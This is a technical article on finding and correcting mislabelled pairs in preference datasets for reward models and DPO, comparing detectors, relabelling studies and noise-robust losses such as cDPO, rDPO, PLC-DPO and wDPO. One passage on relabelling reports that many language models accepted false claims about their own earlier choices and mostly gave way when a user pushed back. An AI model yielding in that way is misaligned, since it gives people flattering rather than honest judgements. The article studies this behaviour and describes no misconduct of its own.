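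| Rule | Recall, random flips | Recall, flips mostly on close pairs | Precision, random flips | Precision, flips mostly on close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag margins below 0 | 84% | 74% | 57% | 58% |
| Flag margins below −0.5 | 69% | 36% | 72% | 55% |

With random flips, the stricter rule loses some recall but gains a lot of precision. With flips on close pairs, it loses half its recall and gains no precision, because it excludes the region that contains 60% of the flips. An analyst who tuned the threshold on random flips would choose the wrong rule for the real errors.

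The flips that a detector misses in this way may also be the most harmful. *Aligning to Illusions* trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the highest margins or the 30% with the lowest. It then counted how often each model's ranking differed from that of a model trained on the original labels. The DeBERTa model's rankings differed on 23% of pairs after the high-margin swaps and 40% after the low-margin swaps. Swapping half of all labels at random gave 44%.

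Some tests therefore inject flips that depend on the pair, as *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* does. For FA-DPO, Xu and colleagues trained a noise model so that roughly the target share of pairs had flip probabilities above a threshold, then reversed the labels of those pairs. This is more realistic than random swapping because the flips depend on the pair, but less realistic in that it flips every pair above the threshold, when real raters get many difficult pairs right.

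Using real annotators' votes avoids having to invent a rule for flipping labels. *RA-DPO* (Wang, Raeissi and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that detect sexist posts, had six annotators' votes on each post. One test replaced the majority label with the vote of one randomly chosen annotator. This changed 17% of the labels in a random sample of posts and none where all six annotators had agreed. An analyst could do the same with MultiPref or HelpSteer2. Because the method counts sincere minority opinions as flips, it tests whether a detector can find labels that the majority would reject, a broader category than mistakes.

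### Relabelling a blind sample

Relabelling tests a detector on the real errors in the dataset. The analyst draws random samples of flagged and unflagged pairs, mixes them, and asks new raters to choose between the two responses in each pair. The raters should see the responses side by side in random order, without the recorded label or the flag.

Estimating recall requires the unflagged sample, which is the less reliable of the two. Suppose the analyst draws 200 pairs from each group in the example and the raters make no mistakes. About 68 of the flagged labels will be flips, which gives a precision of 34%, with a sampling error of about seven points either way. The unflagged sample should contain only 7 or 8 flips, and could easily contain 3 or 12 by chance. When the analyst scales these counts up to all 7,950 unflagged pairs, 3 flips would imply a recall of 85% and 12 would imply 59%.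 The true value is 70%. If recall matters, most of the budget should go to unflagged pairs.

The raters' own mistakes distort the result further. If each new judgement is wrong 20% of the time, raters who read the whole dataset would contradict 830 flagged labels and 1,770 unflagged ones. Someone who counted each contradiction as a flip would put the flip rate at 26% instead of 10%, and recall at 32% instead of 70%. Most of the contradictions in the unflagged group would be new mistakes about sound labels. If the raters' error rate $e$ is known, a simple correction recovers the share of flips from the observed share of contradictions $c$:

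$$\text{share of flips} = \frac{c-e}{1-2e}$$

For the flagged pairs, $c$ is 830/2,050, or 0.405, so the formula gives (0.405 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.34. Taking a majority vote among several raters reduces $e$ mainly on clear comparisons, so raters also need a way to report that neither response is better or that the prompt can be read in two ways.

The recorded label has to stay hidden because people readily accept a choice they did not make. *Aligning to Illusions* tested this effect, called choice blindness, on preference data. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs from the HH-RLHF test set. After some choices, a new page showed only the chosen response and asked the participant to justify choosing it. On four trials per person, the page instead showed the rejected response, under a heading that called it the participant's choice.

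Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of their swaps. One participant had picked an answer that used the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, the same person praised it as specific and accurate.

The result suggests that asking raters to confirm or explain a displayed label is a poor check. They should make the comparison again from the beginning instead. The result does not mean that 91% of preference labels are meaningless, because the swaps took place after people had chosen and so do not measure how often a recorded label is wrong. The page also left out the second response, which made the task partly a test of memory for unfamiliar text. A swap counted as noticed only if the participant explicitly objected, although some of the other justifications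 matched the response the person had originally chosen.

The same precaution applies when a language model does the relabelling. The study tested fifteen models by calmly telling them that they had preferred the response they had actually rejected. Nine of them almost always objected while their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 1.5% of these false attributions when its reasoning was present, but 52% when its first answer was only a label. Models gave way even more often to open disagreement. When a user called the other response much better and asked for reconsideration, the median model gave way 91% of the time. Newer models may be firmer, but a relabelling prompt doesn't need to mention the recorded label.

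### Comparing with a trusted set

Each pair in a trusted set has its original label and a label confirmed by careful experts or repeated judgements. The analyst runs the detector on the original labels and uses the confirmed ones to count its hits and false flags. If 10% of the original labels in a set of 256 pairs were flips, there would be only about 26 flips to find, and a measured recall of 70% could be off by 18 points either way. The false-flag rate, measured on the other 230 pairs, would be accurate to within about five points. Injecting extra flips would narrow the error on recall, but only for random flips.

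*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* used reference sets of about this size, with 256 pairs from TL;DR, a dataset of preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, and 512 from HH-RLHF. Three language models judged each pair, and the researchers reversed a label if all three considered it wrong. Requiring unanimity prevents many bad corrections but leaves any wrong label that one of the models misses. It also doesn't correct biases that the three models share, so people should check at least part of such a set.

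Correcting the flagged labels, training a reward model on the result and measuring its accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor test of the flags, because this accuracy responds very little to label noise. When *Aligning to Illusions* swapped 10% of the training labels, the DeBERTa model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, and it reached chance only when half of the labels were swapped. The average margin had already halved when 16% of the labels were swapped.

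The difference follows from the Bradley–Terry model. If 80% of raters truly prefer a response, a flip rate of 10% lowers the observed share to 74%. The fitted reward difference falls from 1.39 to 1.05, but the same response still has the higher reward. Random flips at a rate below 50% never change which response has the majority of labels in expectation, so they reduce accuracy mainly by making the training data less informative.

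For each of 200 prompts, the study generated 64 responses and used a reward model to pick the best. When half of the reward model's training labels were swapped, its picks were no better than random, according to a model trained on the original labels. Yet the corrupted model's scores for its own picks kept rising as it chose from more responses. Statistical tests on the rankings could detect even 10% corruption, but they needed either several trained models or a reference known to be clean.

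Clean labels can also show how error rates vary within a dataset. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, work with single responses marked good or bad, not with pairs. Each response $x$ has a probability $\mu(x)$ that a good response receives a bad mark and a probability $\nu(x)$ of the reverse, so

$$P(\text{marked good} \mid x) = \big(1-\mu(x)-\nu(x)\big)\,P(\text{truly good} \mid x) + \nu(x).$$

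If 60% of the labels on some type of response are "good", the true share of good responses could be 60% with no labeling errors, or 100% with an error rate of $\mu = 0.4$. The noisy labels look the same in both cases, but a few clean labels on similar responses can distinguish them.

CleanRM sets aside 5% of the training data as clean and trains a small network to predict $\mu$ and $\nu$ for every response. It then converts each mark $r$, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, into an estimate of the true one, $(r-\nu)/(1-\mu-\nu)$. With $\mu = 0.2$ and $\nu = 0.1$, a good mark becomes 1.29 and a bad one −0.14. These values average to 1 over truly good responses and 0 over truly bad ones. Training adjusts the predicted rates until the estimates resemble the clean labels on similar texts. The resemblance is measured by optimal transport, which finds the least total movement needed to turn one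 distribution into another.

Separate error rates helped a lot in a test with simulated errors on HelpSteer. Reward models trained without correction had an $R^2$ of −0.19, which is worse than always predicting the average. Using a single error rate for all responses raised it to 0.10, and using individual rates raised it to 0.34. Clean labels alone were not enough to match this, since the best competing method that used them reached 0.29, the same as the best method without them.

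These scores measure the reward model's predictions, not the accuracy of individual flags. The simulation also treated the datasets' original labels as clean. Still, negative margins have a similar ambiguity, and trusted pairs can help resolve it in the same way.

### Telling pairs apart, or only kinds of pairs

A detector can do better than random selection without separating correct labels from wrong ones within a category. Suppose 20% of the labels on coding prompts are flips, compared with 5% of the labels on other prompts. A rule that flags coding prompts at random has a precision of 20%, well above the flip rate for the whole dataset, but it doesn't help identify which coding labels are wrong.

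Wang and colleagues found a pattern like this in their work on sexism. Each of their preference pairs set the majority label for a post, sexist or not sexist, against the opposite label. They kept posts on which at least five of six annotators agreed and ranked them by how confidently a model contradicted the majority label before any training on the task. They then trained on the top 554 pairs. The table gives the resulting F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged over the two labels.

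| Training pairs | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.543 | 0.533 |
| Most confidently contradicted by the model | 0.582 | 0.575 |
| Random, with the same mix of labels as the row above | 0.588 | 0.575 |

Selecting the model's confident errors improved training by about four points. But almost all of those errors were on posts labelled sexist, and a random selection with the same mix of labels worked just as well. The errors showed which label the model predicted too rarely, but not which individual posts were useful.

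The experiment used short social-media posts and measured how useful the pairs were for training, not whether their labels were wrong, so it does not establish that margins fail to identify individual flips in chat data. It does show that comparing flagged pairs with a random sample is too weak a test. In a preference dataset, flagged pairs may differ from the rest in length, prompt type or the model that wrote the responses. A better test is whether flagged pairs contain more flips than unflagged pairs with a similar mix of these features.

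### Published estimates of noise

Published estimates of the noise in a single dataset differ widely because researchers count different things. The highest come from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They used Cleanlab, a software package that flags a label when a classifier confidently predicts a different one, and divided the number of flags by the number of samples. They did not use optimal transport for these estimates; it is part of the training method they propose.

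Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report a lower figure for HH-RLHF in *RLTHF*. They trained a reward model on all the human labels, then reversed every label whose pair had a negative margin under that model.

| Dataset | Share | Source | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) | 48% | Pan and colleagues | Cleanlab flags |
| HH-RLHF | 44% | *Aligning to Illusions* | Participants' choices that differed from the label |
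| HH-RLHF | 39% | Pan and colleagues | Cleanlab flags |
| HH-RLHF | 25% | Xu and colleagues | Negative reward-model margins |
| TL;DR | 20% | Xu and colleagues | Negative reward-model margins |
| UltraFeedback | 6% | Pan and colleagues | Cleanlab flags |
| HelpSteer | 4% | Pan and colleagues | Cleanlab flags |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1% | Pan and colleagues | Cleanlab flags |

None of these shares is an error rate. The detector in the opening example flags 20.5% of labels when only 10% are flips, and it would flag 15% of a perfect dataset. A flag rate $q$ can be converted into a flip rate only if the detector's recall and false-flag rate are known:

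$$\varepsilon = \frac{q-\text{false-flag rate}}{\text{recall}-\text{false-flag rate}} = \frac{0.205-0.15}{0.70-0.15} = 0.10$$

The 25% figure for HH-RLHF fits a wide range of flip rates. If the reward model ranked 75% of pairs correctly, a quarter of the margins would be negative even with no flips. If it ranked 81% correctly, the flip rate would be about 10%. The flip rate would be 25% only if the model ranked every pair correctly.

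The 39% may also include responses from correctly labelled comparisons. Pan and colleagues counted 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice its 160,800 training pairs, so they apparently judged each response separately, with chosen responses labelled good and rejected ones bad. But a rejected response may be good and merely worse than the chosen one. If the classifier predicts "good" for it, Cleanlab may flag the "bad" label even though the comparison is correct. This may be why the two datasets built from comparisons have such high shares of flagged labels, while the other three, in which each response was rated separately, have low ones. The share for SHP is also close to 50%, which is roughly what a classifier unable to predict the labels at all would produce.

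Xu and colleagues needed the reversed labels as ground truth to test RLTHF, a method that sends people the pairs a language model is most likely to have mislabelled. GPT-4o first labels the dataset, and a reward model is trained on those labels. The method then sorts the pairs by margin, automatically reverses the labels of those with the lowest margins, and sends the next lowest group to people. The next reward model is trained on the corrected pairs and the pairs with high margins, and the cycle repeats. With human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. Accuracy gained about 16 times as much per human label as with randomly chosen pairs, which is good evidence that low margins help locate a labeller's mistakes.

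The accuracy figures are less secure. The scoring answers and the "human" labels supplied during the process both came from a dataset that a reward model had already corrected by reversing some labels, which favours a method built around a reward model. To justify the correction, Xu and colleagues trained models with DPO on the original and the corrected labels, and compared each with a model that had no preference training. On HH-RLHF the win rate was 51.0% with the original labels and 55.7% with the corrected ones. On TL;DR it was 59.4% and 60.2%, a difference small enough to be chance with 4,000 test prompts. They concluded that the reversals fixed more labels than they spoiled. The gain on HH-RLHF is consistent with that, but it could also have come from labels that were more consistent with one another and so easier to learn from.

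A low flag rate can also mislead, because if label errors follow a consistent pattern, a classifier trained on the labels can learn the pattern and agree with them. Pan and colleagues took the small shares flagged in UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF as evidence that these datasets were clean enough to serve as ground truth. UltraFeedback once had a scoring bug, and according to *Aligning to Illusions*, correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. People found the bug by reading the data, months after the dataset's release.

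## What to do with flagged pairs

An analyst can use a detector's flags to decide which labels to check and which to trust less, even when most of the flags are wrong. What to do with a flagged pair depends on the likely cause of the flag.

| Likely cause | Action | Cost if the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped label | Reverse it if a careful second judgement confirms the flip, otherwise give it less weight | A reversal makes a correct label wrong |
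| Near tie | Limit the margin that training builds, or train on the chosen response without the comparison | The model misses a subtle but real difference |
| Underspecified prompt | Write the intended reading into the prompt and label the pair again | The new prompt may not be what users meant |
| Unusual text, or a gap in the base model's knowledge | Keep the pair and its label | A flip may stay in the data |

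The last row covers many flagged pairs. Unflagged pairs should stay too, including those with small positive margins.

### Reversing a label or discounting it

Let $q$ be the probability that a label is a flip. Reversing the label changes its probability of being wrong from $q$ to $1-q$, so reversing helps on average only when $q$ is above one half. The example detector's precision is 34%, well below that threshold.

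Discounting is safer. Write $L(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the ordinary DPO loss, where $m$ is the implicit reward margin. A discounted loss trains on both directions of the pair, in proportion to their probabilities:

$$(1-q)\,L(m) + q\,L(-m)$$

This loss is lowest at $m = \log\frac{1-q}{q}$. That margin is 0.66 for the detector's flagged pairs, 34% of which are flips, and about 3.2 for its unflagged pairs, 4% of which are flips. Training still pushes the margin toward the recorded label in both groups, but to a much smaller value on the flagged pairs. At $q = 0.5$ the best margin is 0, as for a near tie, and above that it is negative, which amounts to partially reversing the label.

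Pair 1 in the running example had an estimated flip probability of 21%, so its label should not be reversed, and its target should be about 1.3. RE-PO estimates a weight of this kind for each pair during training, while RLTHF reverses the most suspect labels.

### Two corrections for a known flip rate

Many developers have no estimate for each pair and use one flip rate $\varepsilon$ for the whole dataset. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives two losses that do this, and they change DPO in opposite directions.

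The first is cDPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023. It applies label smoothing, which means replacing a certain label with a slightly uncertain one. The derivation starts from the probability of the recorded label, $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\sigma(-m)$. The exact loss is the negative logarithm of this mixture. Jensen's inequality implies that the mixture of the two separate losses is at least as large, and cDPO minimises that upper bound:

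$$L_{\text{cDPO}}(m) = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(m) + \varepsilon\,L(-m) = L(m) + \varepsilon m$$

The last step uses the identity $L(-m) = L(m) + m$. This is the discounted loss above with the same $q$ for every pair.

The second loss, robust DPO (rDPO), aims to equal the clean loss on average. Suppose the correct label would give a pair the margin $m$. The recorded label then gives $m$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and $-m$ with probability $\varepsilon$. An unbiased loss $\ell$ has to satisfy two equations:

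$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m) = L(m)$$

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(-m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(m) = L(-m)$$

Multiplying the first by $1-\varepsilon$, the second by $\varepsilon$ and subtracting removes $\ell(-m)$, which leaves

$$L_{\text{rDPO}}(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m) - \varepsilon\,L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon} = L(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

Take a margin of 1.5 and a flip rate of 0.2. The ordinary loss is 0.20 for the recorded label and 1.70 for its reverse.

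$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = 0.8 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 1.70 = 0.50$$

$$L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.20 - 0.2 \times 1.70}{0.6} = -0.30$$

The negative value is correct. If the label had been flipped, the recorded margin would be −1.5 and the rDPO loss would be 2.20. The weighted average of the two losses is 0.8 × (−0.30) + 0.2 × 2.20 = 0.20, which equals the clean loss.

In closed form, cDPO subtracts $\varepsilon$ from the DPO push, and rDPO adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to it. The table uses a flip rate of 0.2 and includes the exact loss for comparison.

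| Margin $m$ | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

rDPO pushes the model harder towards every recorded label, including the flipped ones. The correction works through averaging, because correct labels outnumber flips and their combined extra push is stronger. This requires the model to treat similar pairs alike. A model that could memorise each pair separately would drive every recorded margin up without limit, because the loss has no minimum.

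Given many labels on one pair, a model would also learn something different under each loss. Suppose 70% of the labels favour response A and the developer sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.2.

| Loss | Learned probability that A is better |
|---|---|
| DPO | 0.70 |
| cDPO | 0.62 |
| rDPO | 0.83 |

If a fifth of the labels were flipped by mistake, the true preference for A is 0.83. If there were no mistakes and 30% of raters sincerely prefer B, the true preference for A is 0.70, and rDPO understates the minority's preference. cDPO guards against overconfidence but recovers neither value.

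Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound on rDPO's estimation error for a simplified class of models. Label noise multiplies the bound by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. This factor is 1.7 at a flip rate of 0.2 and 5 at 0.4. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so offsetting a factor of 5 takes 25 times as much data. They assume in the proof that the developer knows $\varepsilon$, but suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice.

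*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares these losses after tuning each one. It also tests its own loss, UDPO, which equals the exact loss apart from a constant. FA-DPO's push has the same form, with a separate flip rate for each pair. The table gives win rates for Llama-3.2-3B against its starting model, with GPT-5 as the judge.

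| Loss | HH-RLHF, no added flips | HH-RLHF, 40% flipped | TL;DR, no added flips | TL;DR, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% | 56.1% |
| cDPO | 85.3% | 70.9% | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| rDPO | 88.0% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 77.3% |
| UDPO | 90.8% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 77.2% |

cDPO did no better than DPO overall, while rDPO did much better. However, rDPO gained 14 points on TL;DR before anyone added flips. IPO, which uses a squared error and makes no correction for flips, reached 86.5% there. So part of rDPO's advantage probably comes from replacing a DPO loss that worked poorly on this dataset. The drop caused by added flips is better evidence of robustness. On HH-RLHF, rDPO lost 4 points at a flip rate of 40% and DPO lost 16.

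Wang and colleagues also prove that setting UDPO's flip rate too high does no harm if everyone truly prefers the same response in each pair. But if 70% of raters sincerely prefer A and the developer sets the flip rate to 0.3, UDPO treats all the minority's labels as errors, and the learned probability for A approaches 1.

The two older losses, cDPO and rDPO, are easy to confuse in code. In TRL, a widely used library for training language models, both take the flip rate through an argument called `label_smoothing`, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. Setting it with the default loss gives cDPO, while rDPO also requires `loss_type="robust"`. A developer who wants rDPO but forgets the second setting weakens the push on every pair instead of strengthening it.

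### PLC-DPO and its three states

A single flip rate treats the goldfish poems and two identical greetings the same way. PLC-DPO instead decides pair by pair, during training, whether a label looks clean, flipped or tied. It first standardises the implicit reward margin:

$$z = \frac{m-\mu}{s}$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of recent margins. The method then gives each state a score:

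$$\begin{aligned}
\text{clean:}\quad & \log \pi_{\text{clean}} + z/\tau_{\text{dir}}\\
\text{flip:}\quad & \log \pi_{\text{flip}} - z/\tau_{\text{dir}}\\
\text{tie:}\quad & \log \pi_{\text{tie}} - |z|/\tau_{\text{tie}}
\end{aligned}$$

The $\pi$ terms are starting weights for the three states, and the two temperatures $\tau$ set how quickly the scores change with $z$. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum gives three weights that add up to 1.

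The clean state uses the loss $L(m)$, and the flip state uses $L(-m)$. The tie state uses $\log(1+e^{|m|})$, which pushes the margin toward 0 from either side. The corrected loss is the weighted sum of the three.

Two safeguards limit the correction. Training uses plain DPO for a warm-up period, which is 7% of the run in the main experiments. After that, a gate mixes the corrected loss with plain DPO according to how far the pair's largest weight exceeds one third. A pair with three equal weights gets only plain DPO, while the mix for a pair with a weight near 1 can be up to 85% corrected loss.

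Cho and colleagues omit the starting weights from their list of settings. The next table uses equal starting weights, which is an assumption, and the temperatures and gate from the main experiments.

| $z$ | Clean | Flip | Tie | Share of corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 76% |
| −0.5 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 53% |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 53% |
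| 1 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 76% |

With equal starting weights, the tie state never has the largest weight. Its score is at most 0, while the clean score is at least 0 when $z$ is positive and the flip score is at least 0 when $z$ is negative. The tie weight peaks at one third when $z=0$, but the gate closes there, so the pairs that should be the clearest ties train with plain DPO. The tie state can have the largest weight only if the developer gives it a larger starting weight than the other states.

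Centring can also make a correctly labelled but difficult pair count as a flip merely because the model has learned other pairs faster. Suppose the running mean is 3, the standard deviation is 2 and a pair has a margin of 1. The model agrees with the label, but $z$ is −1 and the flip state gets a weight of 0.91. Plain DPO would push this margin up with a strength of 0.27, whereas the mixed loss pushes it down with a strength of 0.47. Even starting weights of 0.8 for the clean state and 0.1 for each of the other two would give the flip state a weight of 0.78.

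PLC-DPO nevertheless trains good models. Cho and colleagues compared it with DPO in 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, using a reward model as judge, and it won 60.5% of comparisons on average. The runner-up, which they call rDPO, won 55.5%, but the paper they cite for it is about separating length from quality, so this result may not be for the unbiased correction.

PLC-DPO's advantage over DPO depends on the dataset. It averaged 74% against DPO on HH-Golden and 61% on UltraFeedback, but only 50% to 51% on the other two datasets. Its advantage on those two grew when Cho and colleagues flipped labels in both methods' training data.

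| Labels flipped | Nectar, win rate against DPO | ORPO-mix, win rate against DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 50.9% |
| 20% | 56.5% | 60.5% |
| 30% | 72.3% | 69.5% |

ROPO did nearly as well at 30%, with 69.3% and 68.7%, but it won only 26% of comparisons on the clean Nectar data. PLC-DPO's lead over DPO also grew when Cho and colleagues replaced pairs with exact ties, from 8 points with no pairs replaced to 18.5 points with 30% replaced.

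They tested the method on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing one part at a time and averaging the win rate over four benchmarks. The full method averaged 59.0%. The average fell to 57.6% without the tie state, 51.6% without the flip state, and 48.9% without the warm-up and gate. Reversing labels therefore contributed much more than handling ties, as the small tie weights would suggest.

The flip weights were less reliable. In one diagnostic test with 5% of labels flipped, the average flip weight was 0.07 on the flipped pairs and 0.28 on the others. This is the wrong order, since a higher weight should mark a more suspect label. With 30% flipped, the order was right, with averages of 0.55 on the flipped pairs and 0.43 on the others. The unflipped pairs contain some natural errors, but these can hardly explain why the known flips received below-average weights in the 5% test.

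### wDPO and the highest losses

*wDPO* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also separates flips from ambiguous comparisons, but handles them in successive stages. The name refers to winsorizing, which pulls extreme values towards a threshold instead of discarding them.

The first stage looks for reversed labels, which the paper calls hard noise. It measures how much each pair's loss would fall if its label were reversed. By the identity above, this gain is $-m$, so only pairs with negative implicit reward margins qualify. The sparsemax function then divides a fixed correction budget among the pairs in the batch, giving most of it to the pairs with the largest gains and often nothing to those with small ones.

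Suppose the running example's margins were the implicit reward margins of a batch of ten pairs, and the correction budget were 5% of the batch, or half a label in total. Pair 1, at −1.2, would receive a correction of 0.425, and pair 2, at −0.5, a correction of 0.075. Pairs 3 and 4 also have negative margins but would receive no correction. The correction has the same role as $q$ in the discounted loss, so the push on pair 1 would fall from 0.77 to 0.34 without changing direction.

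The main experiments use a larger budget of 30% and begin the corrections after 30% of training. Results were stable for budgets between 5% and 40%. Sparsemax weights always add up to 1, so the published formulas use the full budget even when a batch has no negative margins. They would then apply the correction to correctly ranked pairs, unless the code includes a further check.

The second stage is meant for ambiguous comparisons. It finds the 70th percentile of the losses in the batch and lowers the losses above it part of the way, which reduces the push from those pairs. These pairs have the lowest margins, because DPO's loss rises as the margin falls. In the running example, they would be pairs 1, 2 and 3, while the near ties at −0.1, 0.0 and 0.1 would keep their full push. For most of training, the second stage therefore mainly reduces the push from pairs that the model ranks against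 the label, whatever the reason. Late in training, when most margins are large and positive, a near tie may have one of the highest losses in its batch.

Liu and colleagues trained on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and flipped some of the labels at random. The table gives the results for Pythia-2.8B. The unsafe share is the percentage of responses that a safety model classified as harmful. Dr.DPO is a variant of DPO designed to be less affected by outlying pairs.

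| Method | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 30% flipped | Unsafe share, no added flips | Unsafe share, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2% | 41.8% | 57.1% | 69.1% |
| cDPO | 45.3% | 42.7% | 60.3% | 71.3% |
| rDPO | 46.5% | 43.0% | 57.8% | 65.7% |
| Dr.DPO | 57.4% | 52.9% | 17.0% | 32.0% |
| wDPO | 59.9% | 55.1% | 13.0% | 22.1% |

wDPO had the best results at every flip rate tested. Its win rate fell by 4.8 points, slightly more than Dr.DPO's, so the win rates show a better method in general but not one that is less sensitive to flips. The unsafe shares are more favourable, since wDPO's rose by 9 points and Dr.DPO's by 15. Here rDPO was barely ahead of cDPO, unlike in the experiments on HH-RLHF and TL;DR, so the ranking of these losses does not carry over reliably from one dataset to another.

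When Liu and colleagues tested each stage alone, capping high losses helped more than correcting labels. This is encouraging if you can't tell flipped labels from difficult pairs, because capping reduces the influence of both and you don't have to decide which label is right.

### Whether to keep small-margin pairs

Researchers disagree about how useful close comparisons are. In *Less is More* (2025), Deng and colleagues select pairs with large margins, combining an external reward model's margin with DPO's implicit margin. *AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, found that pairs with moderate differences in annotated scores worked best. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), Pang, Zhu and colleagues keep even the closest pairs but train on them with a different loss.

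Pang and colleagues define the margin as the difference between a language model's ratings of the two responses. About half of the 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback have a margin below 1. They divided the dataset into three levels of difficulty, drew 5,000 pairs from each and trained Llama-3-8B on each sample with DPO. The pairs with the largest margins produced the best model, and those with the smallest produced the worst. This supports selecting pairs with large margins, at least for DPO.

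They argue that the fault lies in the loss. When two responses are nearly alike, DPO can lower the probability of both. Their method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to the easier pairs, starting with the largest rating differences. It then takes the 7,387 pairs with differences below 0.5, about 12% of the dataset, and trains on their chosen responses alone. The supervised loss for a chosen response of $T$ tokens is its average negative log-probability per token:

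$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_{c,t}\mid x, y_{c,<t})$$

Fine-tuning on only the chosen response doesn't use the rejected one, so the chosen response has to be good but not necessarily better. A flipped label therefore does little harm when both responses are good, but when both are bad, the model learns to imitate a bad answer, which training on the comparison would not directly teach it.

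Pang and colleagues report that MixDPO improves on DPO and several variants, especially on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2. They note that the supervised phase counteracts DPO's tendency towards long responses, so part of the gain may come from supervised training on any reasonable text. Running the same phase on chosen responses from easy pairs would test whether close pairs contribute anything beyond that.

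The three approaches conflict less than their recommendations suggest. Close pairs can be poor material for DPO even if their chosen responses are useful for imitation. The studies do disagree about whether moderate margins are better than large ones, but this may depend on how each study measures a margin. A large rating difference may mean that the rejected response is obviously broken and teaches little. A large implicit reward margin means that the model being trained has already learned the pair, whereas a large reward-model margin does not show what that model has learned.

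These margins measure something different from a base model's likelihood margin. A rating difference of 0.2 means a judge found the responses close, but the base model might still give the pair a margin of −1.2 because one response contains unusual words. The threshold of 0.5 therefore does not apply to the running example. Rating differences also cannot reveal a flipped label in a dataset like UltraFeedback, where the higher rating decides the label, so the difference is never negative.

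For pairs diagnosed as near ties, the supervised loss is a sensible choice if someone has checked that the chosen responses are good. Otherwise, a discounted loss with $q$ near 0.5 keeps the margin small without teaching the model to imitate either response. Another option is γ-PO, which sets lower targets for such pairs.

### Rewriting an underspecified prompt

Changing the loss cannot fix an underspecified prompt. Discounting the pair or using a tie loss keeps the model from learning only one reading, but it also discards what raters preferred under each reading. Rewriting the prompt can recover that information.

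The PostgreSQL prompt would yield two useful pairs. If the new prompt asks for terminal output, the response with the command prompt becomes the chosen one, and if it asks for an explanation, the other response does. New raters should label both pairs, since the base model may misread the added sentence.

Users will keep sending the original prompt, so the developer still has to decide how the model should respond to it. If 90% of raters had the terminal in mind, the developer can keep the original pair with $q = 0.1$. If raters split evenly, a response that asks which reading the user meant might be a better training example. The developer should have people judge such a response, because language-model judges tend to score clarifying questions below answers that cover several readings.

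Rewriting prompts takes time, so it makes sense to start with those that occur often or where the wrong reading would have serious consequences. Reversing the label is always the wrong repair, since it only replaces one group's reading with the other's.

### When a model corrects its own labels

PLC-DPO and wDPO both judge labels with the model they are training, so they risk confirming the model's own mistakes. Suppose the early labels teach the model that longer answers are better. The method then reverses some correct labels that favour short answers, and training on the reversed labels strengthens the preference for length. The margins on those pairs fall further, which makes the reversals look even more justified.

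In this situation, the corrected dataset gets worse even as fewer of its labels contradict the model. An analyst who tracked only the number of contradictions would conclude that the noise was disappearing.

Cho and colleagues reply with several safeguards. They measure the margin against a frozen reference model, use the running mean and spread to keep its scale stable, and use the warm-up and gate to delay corrections until the model has learned something. They also treat the three weights as constants within each update, so the model cannot lower its loss by changing a pair's state. This last safeguard works only within a single update, because the next time the pair comes up, the method computes new weights from a model that the earlier corrections have already changed.

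They tested these safeguards with 20% of the labels flipped. The average flip weight was 0.47 on the flipped pairs and 0.20 on the rest, and the AUROC for recognising flips was 0.73. In their other diagnostic test, the AUROC at the same flip rate was 0.49, about chance. They call the flips in that test hard-pair corruption, which may explain the gap. Even with the higher AUROC, about 62% of the total flip weight fell on unflipped pairs, because they were four times as common.

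When Cho and colleagues delayed the corrections by extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training, the AUROC stayed at 0.73 and the average win rate on three benchmarks rose from 71.0% to 73.6%. With the original warm-up, the first fifth of training accounted for only 1.9% of the total correction. These results make it unlikely that the method depends on errors from the first few updates.

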